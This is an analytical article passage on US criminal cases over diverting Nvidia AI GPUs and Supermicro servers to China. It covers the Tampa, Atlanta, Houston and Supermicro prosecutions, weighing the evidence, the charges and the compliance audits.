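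## The Tampa case: a real estate company as chip buyer

The alleged exporter in Tampa, Florida, was Janford Realtor, a real estate company by name, whereas ALX and Earthmade claimed to be in the computer trade. Prosecutors say Janford never took part in a property deal. On November 19, 2025, agents arrested four men over the alleged exports, and a court unsealed their indictment the same day.

Two of the men, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled Janford, according to the Justice Department. Ho, 34, is a US citizen born in Hong Kong, and Li, 38, is a Chinese national who was living in California. The others are Jing Chen, 45, a Chinese national living in Tampa on a student visa, and Brian Raymond, 46, of Huntsville, Alabama, whose electronics company allegedly supplied GPUs. The indictment accuses all four of conspiring from September 2023 to November 2025 to send controlled GPUs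 to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

Janford gave an address in a Tampa office building, but Axelbank reported in *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* (2025) that the address was phony. US Attorney Gregory Kehoe told him that the company "was a complete front". In May 2025, Ho tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty".

A real estate company is a strange choice of front, since a front company should look like a plausible buyer. Ho and Li may have used a company they already had. The attempted name change suggests that Ho saw the problem, though he could also argue that he was openly moving into a new line of business. Trading computer hardware under an odd name is not a crime, but Janford's name and lack of property deals would make it hard to claim that it needed hundreds of data centre GPUs for itself.

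### The four alleged exports

Prosecutors say the first two exports took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The chips went through Malaysia, according to StratNews Global. The A100, released in 2020, was two product generations old by then but still needed a licence for export to China. By Nvidia's specifications, its total processing performance is just under 5,000, and the 400 chips together had about as much computing power as 126 H200s.

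The other two exports were supposed to go through Thailand but never reached China. One involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, and the other 50 separate H200s. The Justice Department did not announce how many H100s the supercomputers contained, but at eight each there would have been 80.

Prosecutors accuse the group of falsifying paperwork, creating fake contracts and lying about where the GPUs were going. When they announced the case, they did not say which documents were used for which shipments. Axelbank reported that the goods were sent to other front groups in Malaysia and Thailand, but did not name the groups.

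The public evidence that the 400 A100s reached China is also thin. Prosecutors in Tampa have cited payments from China and claimed that the exports were completed. They have announced nothing comparable to the evidence in the Earthmade case, where an alleged conspirator wrote to an official that the servers had gone to a Chinese buyer. They may well have stronger evidence that they have not made public, such as messages or delivery records.

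The charges differ a lot between the four men:

| Defendant | Export violations | Smuggling | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Raymond | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Li | 1 | 1 | None |
| Chen | 1 | 1 | None |

Each man also faces one count of conspiracy to violate the export law and one of conspiracy to launder money. Ho's four export counts presumably correspond to the four shipments. Li allegedly co-owned Janford with Ho but faces only one export count, so prosecutors may have little evidence connecting him to the other three shipments. The law punishes an attempted export as severely as a completed one, so the charges over the failed shipments are not necessarily weaker.

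### The supplier

According to Fortune (2025), the indictment describes Raymond as the chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. Fortune linked him to a company called Bitworks. Neither Bitworks nor Nvidia replied to Fortune's questions.

Prosecutors say the American supplier in the Tampa case was part of the conspiracy, whereas the resellers in the two Los Angeles cases allegedly lied to American manufacturers about the end user. Manufacturers that sell through distributors rely partly on them to know who the customers are. If the charges are right, the supplier was best placed to question a real estate company's order for 400 A100s but already knew the reason for it.

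Selling GPUs from Alabama to Florida requires no export licence, so Raymond's guilt depends on whether he knew that Janford would send them on to China. The Justice Department says he and the others knew the exports needed licences, but it quoted no messages when it announced the charges. Janford's name was an obvious warning sign, and prosecutors could argue that Raymond deliberately ignored it. He could reply that companies often buy equipment through affiliates with unrelated names, or that Ho told him the chips were staying in the United States.

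Raymond did not respond to requests for comment, according to 256 Today's *Huntsville man arrested in scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (2025). The AI cloud company Corvex said that he had been a consultant and was about to become an employee, but that it had withdrawn the offer.

### The $3.89 million

The Justice Department says the group received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, which funded the scheme. Much of that money probably went on hardware, although Axelbank's report that the men "made nearly $4 million" makes it sound like profit.

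The sum looks too small to have paid for everything. The Earthmade order implies a price of roughly $35,000 per GPU. At that price, 50 H200s and 80 H100s would cost about $4.6 million, not counting the A100s. The customers may have paid only deposits on the two orders that agents stopped, or sent some of the money through other countries. The H100 machines may also have held fewer GPUs than this estimate assumes.

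The transfers are useful evidence because Janford apparently had no property business that could explain them. Bank staff may not have known that, and might have mistaken money from abroad for a foreign client's deposit on a house. The realtor's name may therefore have disguised the payments better than the shipments.

### How agents stopped the later shipments

The Justice Department says only that law enforcement "disrupted" the third and fourth exports. It has not said what first led agents to Janford, or where and when they intercepted the goods.

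Kehoe told Axelbank that a Tampa realty company sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand was "a round peg in a square hole", which may hint at how the investigation began. Export filings list the exporter and the goods, so an analyst could have noticed the mismatch without knowing anything about the buyer. The first two shipments would have created such records, perhaps in time for agents to watch for the next ones, which would explain why they stopped only the later exports. But Kehoe did not say that the mismatch started the investigation, and a tip, a bank report or a query from a manufacturer could also have done so.

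An odd company name alone would probably not have let agents hold the chips for long. Exports of these chips to Malaysia and Thailand generally needed no licence at the time, so agents needed some reason to think the chips were really going to China. The messages or payment records that provided that reason may not have existed when the A100s left, or agents may not have had them yet.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, used the case to argue for a law requiring location verification for powerful chips, ArcaMax reported. Such a system might have revealed where the A100s went after Malaysia, if it worked on older chips and the new owners could not disable it. It would have been less useful for stopping the shipments, because chips cannot transmit their location while boxed.

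### Pleas, sentences and forfeiture

After the arrests, Ho and Chen were in custody and Raymond was free on bond, according to ArcaMax. Li first appeared in court in California the next day. CBS News' *Justice Department charges 4 men in U.S.* (2025) reported that it was not immediately clear whether the men had lawyers who could speak for them.

The current status of the charges is unclear. Fortune (2026) still described them as allegations in May 2026. In December 2026, EconoTimes listed Tampa among five cases that together included guilty pleas, judgments and the ruling that excluded key evidence, but it did not link any of these to Tampa. Some of the pleas came from the Houston and Supermicro cases. One or more of the Tampa defendants may also have pleaded guilty or been sentenced.

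Prosecutors want the court to forfeit the 50 H200s, which would make them government property. Forfeiture in the criminal case would require a conviction, although the government can also bring a separate civil case against the goods. Prosecutors did not mention the ten supercomputers when they announced the forfeiture request, so agents may have seized the H200s while the supercomputers stayed with a seller.

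### The Atlanta case: servers for Thai companies

The Atlanta case, which includes the two failed orders in the names of Thai companies, concerns a much larger plan. Of the three defendants, Tommy Shad English ran an electronics distributor in Georgia, Matthew Kelly ran a consulting and systems company in New York, and Stanley Yi Zheng ran a Hong Kong company that supposedly sold fitness electronics.

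In October 2023, according to the Justice Department, English ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company. At eight GPUs each, the 600 servers would hold 4,800 GPUs, twelve times the number of A100s in the Tampa case. English certified that the servers were not going to China and paid more than $20 million toward the order in January 2024.

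Later accounts give a different size for the order. The complaint includes a December 2023 purchase order for 232 servers worth about $61.8 million, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* (2026). This may have been a first batch or a reduced version. The model number on the purchase order matches a Supermicro server, and CRN concluded that the seller, which prosecutors did not name or charge, was probably Supermicro.

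English seems to have exposed the deal himself. While discussing a coming compliance review, he asked the seller to copy in Zheng and Kelly. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the list. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the end user, and the seller put the order on hold and returned the money. In April 2024, English tried again with a second Thai company. The Justice Department says he wanted 500 servers, while CRN reports 500 H100s, which would fill only about 63 eight-GPU servers.

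Nvidia told CRN that the "would-be smugglers failed to clear our diligence process". The outcome supports this, although English's email made the seller's job easier. The review was already due, so the companies might have caught the problem without the email.

BIS had also received an anonymous email in early 2024, with screenshots of messages between English, Zheng and others about the deal. The sender may have worked for one of the companies. On February 13, 2026, border officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport on his return from Rome and took his phone and laptop. The phone contained a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership". Prosecutors filed their complaints five weeks later, so the phone may have supplied the evidence of intent they had been missing.

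The most incriminating messages the Justice Department has published are between Kelly and Zheng. In March 2024, Kelly drafted a note to possible partners saying he had customers in China, which he called "a banned country for distribution". Zheng told him to remove every mention of China because it would attract the US government's attention. When Kelly said he had already told other people, Zheng answered that "no one can hold it as evidence" against them.

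The evidence about English is more mixed. He was in the group chat when Zheng discussed what the chips were worth in China, and prosecutors say this shows that all three knew the destination. But a trader might discuss Chinese prices without planning to sell there. English also wrote that he wanted assurance "in writing" that nothing illegal was going on. That message could help him argue that the others misled him, but it could also hurt him because it shows that he suspected a problem before he signed papers naming a Thai end user.

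Agents arrested Zheng on March 22, 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. At that point they faced complaints but no indictment.

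## Operation Gatekeeper in Houston

On October 10, 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Nicholas Ganjei, the chief federal prosecutor in Houston, called it the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Prosecutors have also charged Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who allegedly hired workers to disguise Nvidia hardware in New Jersey, and Benlin Yuan, who allegedly helped try to recover it after federal agents seized it. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty.

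Prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper on December 8, 2025. President Trump announced the same day that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China, and the controversy over his decision overshadowed the case, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026).

### Hsu's orders from Lenovo

Hsu, 43, lived near Houston and had kept Hao Global as a dormant company since 2014. In October 2024 it began buying data centre hardware. It agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000, or about $22,900 each, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). The business addresses it gave were vacant office suites.

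The Wire China, citing court documents that include Hsu's plea agreement, reported that the supplier was Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The first order cost $10.8 million and was for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight GPUs. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November 2024 a logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

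The next customer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. On January 15, 2025, it wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards worth $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. He tried to export the first 32 boards through Atlanta in February, but BIS agents stopped them. The shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to CyberScoop. Hsu then switched to a network of warehouses around New York.

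Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork. It said it had cooperated fully with the authorities, and nothing in the court documents indicates that it took part in the scheme. But a long-dormant company with an empty office had agreed to buy $160 million of controlled hardware and named a foreign end user for the second order. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who has studied chip smuggling, asked whether Lenovo should have checked its customer more carefully.

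Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million that the Justice Department traced to China. Much of the money passed through other countries first, including Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia. Hao Global paid its North Carolina supplier about $53 million, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Chinese customers therefore seem to have funded nearly everything Hsu bought. The $1.5 million deposit is particularly useful evidence because it connects a specific payer to a specific order.

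### What reached China and what agents stopped

The $160 million in the guilty plea covers GPUs that Hsu exported or tried to export. According to Click2Houston, investigators estimated that about $50 million worth reached China and that they stopped about $100 million more from being exported. At Hsu's average price, $50 million would buy about 2,200 GPUs.

Most of the $100 million was probably hardware that Hsu had agreed to buy but never received. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's complaint against Yuan, put Hsu's purchases at $60 million or more, slightly above the $53 million in reported payments. By either figure, Hao Global never bought roughly $100 million worth of the hardware. The 32 baseboards stopped in Atlanta were worth only about $6 million at the average price of that order.

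The evidence that Hsu's chips reached China is stronger than what prosecutors have published in the Tampa case. Fox cited shipping records tracking Hsu's GPUs to mainland China and Hong Kong, some through Singapore and Malaysia. Hsu has also pleaded guilty. The public documents don't establish who used the chips.

The "more than $50 million" in seized goods and cash covers the whole investigation and shouldn't be subtracted from Hsu's $160 million, because some of the seized hardware seems to have come from other buyers. In the New Jersey warehouse where Gong's workers relabelled goods, agents found two bills of lading from a Massachusetts retailer and an invoice for 100 H200s made out to an Australian company. The hardware from that warehouse was worth about $30.3 million. Adding the Atlanta boards, a smaller shipment from Virginia and a $1 million payment to an undercover agent brings the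 total to about $38 million. The Justice Department did not itemise the rest in its announcement.

### The SANDKYAN labels

Gong, 43, is a former IBM engineer whose Brooklyn company provided IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses. O'Neill (2025), another BIS agent, alleged in *Criminal Complaint* that straw buyers (people buying for hidden customers) obtained the GPUs by claiming they were for users in the United States or in countries such as Taiwan and Thailand. According to the complaint against Gong, the goods then went to American warehouses, where his workers disguised them.

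Gong allegedly organised the work in a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". The workers covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with stickers that read SANDKYAN. Agents searched for a company or brand of that name and found none. On April 29, 2025, Gong told the group to expect 60 units, which O'Neill took to mean baseboards, and that evening a member reported that they had finished all 60. If each board held eight GPUs, the workers relabelled 480 GPUs in a day.

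One member of the chat asked for measurements so that new stickers would exactly cover the barcode and the Nvidia trademark. On May 8 the same member wrote that the new labels read "MADE IN CHINA", but agents later found boxes from the warehouse marked "Made in Taiwan".

The goods were supposed to go from the New Jersey warehouse to a shipping company in New York. Starting in March 2025, that company's export filings described goods as adapters that needed no licence, listed their destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's airport, and left the export classification blank. One bill of lading from that month covered three pallets of "adapter groups" and named the Hong Kong logistics company as the recipient. The shipper's instructions and invoices for the same shipment listed 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group". Agents inferred from the matching description that these were GPUs.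 The inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than the New Jersey boards, which agents could open and examine.

Prosecutors also have to show what Gong knew. One of his workers told agents that Gong never explained what the labels were for. The worker had seen videos about the export rules and suspected that the job was "not a good thing". He may have had reason to please investigators, because they arrested him on an immigration charge on May 29, 2025, before he gave his statement. However, the group chat supports much of his account.

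It's hard to think of an innocent reason for covering the manufacturer's name and barcodes on working hardware, though Gong could argue that he only provided a labelling service and left the exports to his client. He also belonged to a second chat group, named after the Hong Kong logistics company and its "New York Equipment Label Changing Service", which suggests he knew who the client was, though not necessarily that the client lacked a licence.

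### The $1 million payment

On May 10, 2025, agents received information that a warehouse in New Jersey held pallets of GPUs bound for China. The complaints don't identify the source. The same day, agents interviewed a representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse. The representative gave them photographs of earlier shipments, details about the workers and the schedule for the next job. Fourteen pallets were already there and another 26 were on the way.

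An undercover agent who spoke Mandarin visited two days later and watched two workers replace labels. One told him that the new labels were for "export purposes" but did not want to discuss the export problems. On May 13, BIS removed all the GPUs. They included 728 H200s on 91 baseboards, as well as A100s on baseboards and in servers.

BIS didn't immediately reveal that it had the goods, and the people waiting for them concluded the undercover agent had stolen them. Members of the second chat group soon asked Gong's worker about surveillance footage, licence plates and drivers. On May 20 the agent contacted a man who said "his lawyer" had sent a letter demanding the goods. The man offered $1 million for their return and asked the agent to write a fake invoice to justify the payment. The government had set up a bank account in Houston to receive the money.

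The man first wanted someone to inspect the hardware, and Fox alleges that Yuan, 58, arranged the inspection. Yuan ran Asiacom Americas, the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data centre company, and at least four of the six inspectors worked for him. When an alleged conspirator asked him to make sure the inspectors didn't tell the undercover agent where the goods were going or mention "[our] end in China", Yuan replied, "Alright."

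On May 27, undercover agents watched the inspectors open the boxes. The inspectors carried photographs of the disguised boards and an inventory that began with "91 H200 GPU baseboards", the same number BIS had counted. This is strong evidence that the people trying to recover the so-called adapters knew what they really were. They sent the $1 million later that day. Three trucks arrived the next morning, but BIS agents openly detained the goods.

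According to Fox, Yuan joined the conspiracy on or about May 21, eight days after the government secretly took the goods. The hardware was by then unlikely to reach China, but this may not help his defense much. In *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a conspiracy does not automatically end when the government secretly makes its goal impossible. That case also involved people who came to collect goods that police had already seized. Yuan could still argue that he thought he was helping a business partner recover stolen property, and that nobody had told him it was going to China illegally. Prosecutors would most likely respond by citing the request not to mention China.

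### The search for a cover story

After the detention, one member of the recovery group wrote, "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone." Investigators obtained the messages anyway. An employee of Yuan's company had agreed to act as an informant after agents approached him. Fox wrote that the informant received no money or leniency, though he was seeking permanent residency in the United States, which the defence could use to question his motives.

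The informant identified one of the people in the recovery group's chat and sent agents photographs and shipping documents. Fox also quoted messages and voice notes between Yuan and senior colleagues at the Beijing parent company, but did not explain how agents obtained them. They may have come from the informant, a seized phone or a search of someone's account.

On June 3, BIS sent a detention notice to a lawyer who had been waiting outside the warehouse. The group now needed someone to explain who owned the goods and what they were for. Two days later, one of Yuan's superiors circulated a document outlining possible supply chains. In one version, a Singapore company bought the hardware and sold it to a company in Colorado, which leased it to Yuan's company.

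A second document, sent to a chat that included Yuan, listed the weaknesses of this story:

- The Colorado company was a shell that could not withstand a thorough BIS investigation. Its defenders could build it "a simple company website".
- Naming the Singapore company might lead BIS to examine its bank records.
- Nobody could explain 100 H200 cards that belonged to another owner, or 29 motherboards.
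- Contracts, purchase orders and invoices between the supposed trading partners were missing, so someone would have to fill them in.

The last point comes close to an explicit plan to fabricate evidence. The document also included a question about whether the proposed transaction would violate US export rules, since Yuan's company had Chinese owners.

Yuan's part is less clear. The Justice Department says he "directed discussions" about the story, but in the messages Fox quoted, his colleagues do most of the drafting. Yuan wrote on May 28 that they needed to work out a response quickly "based on the facts". On June 7 he warned in a voice note that if his company posed as the customer, the dates on some documents would be wrong, and that manipulation would be "quite obvious".

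Fox understood this to mean that Yuan knew his company was not the real customer. That is probably right, but Yuan may also have been arguing against the plan. The complaint contains no evidence that anyone gave BIS the finished story.

### The GPUs in the Virginia office

The informant also led agents to a second batch of hardware. On May 17, four days after the goods disappeared in New Jersey, a colleague in Beijing asked Yuan to find storage space for a friend at short notice. Yuan gave the address of his office in Sterling, Virginia. When asked about space there, he replied, "GPU Servers? Storing for how long?"

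An alleged conspirator from a Shenzhen technology company then asked the informant to replace the Nvidia labels with new ones. The informant removed the Nvidia labels and gave them to the agents, but did not add false ones because Yuan was "concerned there could be problems", according to a colleague's message. Yuan apparently refused to let his staff use fake labels, which could help him at trial, but could also hurt him because it suggests that he recognised the labels as suspicious.

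A truck collected the GPUs on June 2, and agents followed the shipment to a New Jersey warehouse that normally handled only imports. By the time they visited the next day, someone had labelled the GPUs "Contactor controllers". The packing slip named a German company as the recipient. An employee of the Shenzhen company had used his own passport to register the German company at the German consulate in China.

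After the agents' visit, the paperwork changed to list Taiwan as the destination, by way of San Francisco, and the Massachusetts retailer as the seller. BIS detained the shipment on June 6 and opened the boxes on June 10. They contained 85 A100s worth about $663,000, a fraction of the first batch's value, but this time agents had followed the goods from a named company's office through two false destinations.

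### The H200 decision in court

Gong and Yuan's trial was due to begin on June 15, 2026. Lawyers for one of them asked for records of Trump's deliberations with Nvidia and China, arguing that the records might prove their client's innocence, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026).

Prosecutors replied that distribution of the chips was not licensed at the time of the alleged scheme in 2025. Their argument is much stronger. Trump's announcement came about six months after the events in the complaints, so it can't have affected what either man believed at the time, and an H200 exporter still needs a licence. A jury might nevertheless be reluctant to convict people for sending China a product that the president has since agreed to let Nvidia sell there. Liz Cannon, a former Justice Department supervisor of export cases, suggested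 that prosecutors call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain that the president's comments had not changed the policy in force during the alleged scheme.

In early June, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material. He treated the president as part of the prosecution and indicated that he would dismiss the case if they didn't comply. Prosecutors argued that the communications were privileged. On June 15, Hoyt withdrew the order, deciding that prosecutors had already met their disclosure obligations, and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). He did not rule on whether the new H200 policy excuses earlier exports. No verdict in the case appears to be public.

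Prosecutors have charged Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods and Yuan with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. Yuan's charge carries the longer maximum sentence. Asiacom and the attorneys for both men did not respond to The Wire China, and Hsu's lawyer declined to comment.

Hsu faces up to 10 years in prison for smuggling, and Hao Global could be fined twice its gross gain from the offence. Hsu could also lose his US citizenship because of his plea, CyberScoop reported. The court released him on bond and scheduled his sentencing for February 18, 2026, but no sentence or new date appears to be public. He agreed to cooperate with prosecutors, according to Covering Katy News, so the court may be waiting until he has testified against others.

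## The Supermicro case

Prosecutors in New York have charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the server maker Supermicro in 1993, and two other men with conspiring to divert the company's servers to China. In the Los Angeles cases, resellers allegedly lied to manufacturers about who would use their servers, but here prosecutors say that Liaw took part in the deception while he was on Supermicro's board. The alleged trade was also far larger than in the Los Angeles cases. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use.

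A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the indictment in *United States v. Liaw* on March 19, 2026. Liaw, 71, was a senior vice president and board member of Supermicro. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". All three faced charges of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods from the United States and to defraud the government.

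Sun has since pleaded guilty and Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Chang has not appeared in court. No jury has heard the evidence, so everything beyond Sun's admissions is still an allegation.

### From the factory to China

Prosecutors call the Southeast Asian buyer "Company-1" and Supermicro "the U.S. Manufacturer". The servers allegedly took the following route, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*:

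1. Liaw and Chang told executives at Company-1 to order servers from Supermicro. The executives and the defendants prepared false documents that named Company-1 as the end user.
2. Supermicro assembled the servers, often in the United States, and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan.
3. The servers went from Taiwan to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
4. A logistics company repackaged them in unmarked boxes.
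5. The boxes went to China, where third-party brokers working with Liaw and Chang had customers.

A customs officer would have had little reason to question the first three steps, because the machines were real, passed through the manufacturer's own premises, and went to the company that had ordered them. The repackaging happened after the goods reached Southeast Asia. An officer at an American port could have caught the allegedly false label on ALX's December 2024 shipment, but a similar check here would probably have found nothing wrong.

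Liaw's position also mattered, because a reseller with a false customer has to get past the manufacturer's sales and compliance staff. If the charges are right, Liaw supported Company-1's orders while he was Supermicro's senior vice president for business development.

Reports differ on when the scheme started. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, dated it to around 2024. A later version of the same Reuters story, published by AsiaOne (2026) under the same title, gave October 2023. Both may be right, since people can agree on a scheme months before the first order. If the conspiracy began on the earlier date, the charges came 29 months later.

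### The two figures

Company-1 bought servers worth $2.5 billion, and the Department of Justice says it did so at the defendants' direction. The Department has not said that all of the servers reached China, and the only diversion it has put a value on is smaller. News reports often describe a conspiracy to divert the full $2.5 billion, and prosecutors may well believe there was one.

Prosecutors say that at least $510 million in US-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They may have chosen these weeks because their records for them are the most complete. The place of assembly matters for the smuggling charge.

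Even the smaller figure, $510 million, is roughly equal to the alleged totals in the ALX, Earthmade, Tampa and Houston cases combined. At about $280,000 per server, the price in the Earthmade order, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers and $2.5 billion about 8,900. The real numbers were probably lower, because some of Company-1's servers may have held the newer and more expensive B200.

Official statements leave the number of diverted servers unclear. In the Washington announcement, the head of the FBI's New York office accused the defendants of diverting "hundreds of servers", but the New York version of his statement has "significant quantities" instead. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants used thousands of dummy servers to stand in for the missing ones, which suggests that the number diverted was in the thousands.

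The AI Diffusion Rule probably explains the timing of the $510 million, because it would soon have required licences for sales across Southeast Asia. One message in the indictment, apparently from Liaw, reads "Let us run fast before May 13!", according to Fortune (2026). The Trump administration dropped the rule that month, but buyers could not have counted on this in April.

The message shows that the sender was in a hurry, but it is weak evidence of where he thought the servers were going. A smuggler would have wanted to finish before the rule closed the route, and a genuine data centre company would have wanted its servers before it had to wait for a licence.

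### Who Company-1 might be

Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified it as OBON Corp., a Bangkok-based company, citing anonymous people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

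Trade records give the identification some independent support. Supermicro paused shipments to Company-1 in October 2024, and OBON's imports under the customs code for AI servers fell steeply at around the same time. They began to recover in 2025 and rose sharply in April and May. The spring rise is weak evidence, because any Thai buyer had reason to hurry before the new rule. The autumn fall is more specific to Company-1, since a pause by one manufacturer should not have affected other manufacturers' customers. OBON is therefore the most likely candidate for Company-1, but neither prosecutors nor a court has confirmed the identification.

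US authorities have not publicly accused OBON of wrongdoing. Bloomberg found that the phone number on OBON's website no longer worked, and the company did not answer an email. A building employee at OBON's official address confirmed that OBON staff worked there but refused to let a reporter in.

OBON announced in May 2024 that it would put Nvidia servers in a small Bangkok data centre and launch a business called Siam AI Cloud. Siam AI, a separate company, later became Thailand's first official Nvidia cloud partner. Its chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, ran OBON until at least May 2024. He told Bloomberg that he left OBON when he launched Siam AI and so could not comment on the suspicions about OBON. He said Siam AI was not involved and imported GPUs for its own use. The company also said it was committed to following US export law and did not share an office with OBON.

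Bloomberg's sources also said that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several end customers. The evidence is weaker here, because records of imports into Thailand do not show who received the servers afterwards. Alibaba denied any business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers, and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Alibaba is known to rent chips in other countries, which was generally legal at the time, so it had a lawful way to use the same hardware.

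### The shipment holds

Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious of Company-1 fairly early. Company-1 brought in nearly $100 million in revenue in the quarter ending June 2024 and was at one point Supermicro's 11th most profitable customer. In October 2024 the team paused shipments because sales were growing so fast, and started an audit. Shipments later resumed. The team imposed another hold in April 2025 but quickly lifted it, and the alleged $510 million diversion began that month.

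Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted and to weaken the audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarises the indictment, Chang and Company-1's executives managed the auditors' access. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases.

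The leases show that someone at Supermicro was sensibly asking whether there was a data centre to house the servers. An eight-GPU H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts at full load, so $2.5 billion worth of servers would need at least several tens of megawatts, before counting the power for cooling. A data centre of that size is hard to hide or invent. However, a lease alone does not prove that the space and power exist. The auditors could have checked with a landlord or electricity company, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether anyone did.

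### The August 2025 audit

Supermicro's compliance team ordered another review in the summer of 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the servers that Company-1 was supposedly storing had already gone to China. The defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with non-working replicas of Supermicro servers. Prosecutors have published photographs of some of the replicas in a warehouse that Company-1 rented.

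The replicas were useful because the servers were supposed to be in storage. An auditor at a working data centre would expect to see machines running and could ask for a log-in or a record of their power use. An auditor who only counted boxes and compared labels in a warehouse could leave satisfied, although switching on a few machines would have exposed the deception.

The storage of so many servers should also have seemed odd. AI chips lose value quickly as new ones come out, so a company with a real use for them would normally install them as soon as it could. A late building or power supply can cause an innocent delay, but that explanation would have become less convincing the longer the servers stayed in their boxes.

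Company-1 allegedly paid for off-site entertainment for one of the Supermicro auditors during the August visit. This could have been an attempt to buy a favourable report or to get the auditor out of the warehouse. Business hosts often entertain visitors, so it doesn't prove that the auditor knew of any wrongdoing. Prosecutors have not charged any auditor.

A few days after the audit, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. The hold was still in force when the grand jury returned its indictment in March 2026. BIS has not explained why it made the request. The timing suggests that officials already had doubts about Company-1, whatever Supermicro's auditors had concluded.

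Supermicro's compliance team stopped or reviewed the trade three times in about ten months, so it is a little unfair to say, as one white-collar lawyer told Fortune (2026), that the compliance function had apparently failed to detect the scheme. The team had good reasons to be suspicious but seems to have relied on documents and warehouse visits that people with an interest in the sales could manipulate.

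### The Commerce Department's visit

In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification of Company-1's purchases. Prosecutors allege that Sun and a broker prepared for it by reusing some of the dummy servers from August, moving labels and serial number stickers onto them and packing them in Supermicro boxes. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection.

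Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, and prosecutors released two still images that they say show Sun and the broker at work. Prosecutors have not said who operated the cameras or when investigators obtained the footage. It is also unclear whether the officer recognised the fakes that day or investigators identified them later.

BIS had asked for the shipment hold more than three months before the visit, so its suspicions can't have started with the video. The video is still powerful evidence, because a seller can claim that he misunderstood an invoice or that a customer misled him, but it is much harder to explain why someone would put real serial numbers on fake servers just before a government inspection.

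The images cannot show where the real servers went, and they do not show that Liaw, who does not appear in them, knew about the preparations. To prove that the servers reached China, prosecutors will probably rely on the encrypted messages in which the defendants allegedly discussed Chinese delivery locations, and perhaps on testimony from Sun.

### The messages about Liaw

Some of the messages in the indictment concern what Liaw knew. In March 2025, according to Fortune, an executive sent him a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and added, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure the executive and kept asking about GPU orders.

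In August 2025 a broker sent Liaw a link to a Justice Department announcement of arrests for AI chip smuggling. The announcement was probably about the ALX case, which prosecutors in Los Angeles made public that month. Liaw replied with sobbing emojis. Prosecutors say he kept working with Chang and Sun afterward.

These exchanges are good evidence that Liaw knew about the rules and that people were facing prosecution for breaking them. That could help prosecutors prove wilfulness, but they still have to prove he knew Company-1's servers were going to China. An executive who believed his customer was genuine might also reassure a nervous colleague. The emojis are harder to interpret, since he could have been worried about himself or about the effect of a crackdown on sales.

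The Justice Department's description of the encrypted messages is more damaging. If Liaw himself discussed where in China to send the servers, he would find it very hard to argue that Company-1 had fooled him. But the department attributes these conversations to the defendants as a group and its announcement does not quote the messages, so a jury would need to see who wrote each one.

### Sun's guilty plea

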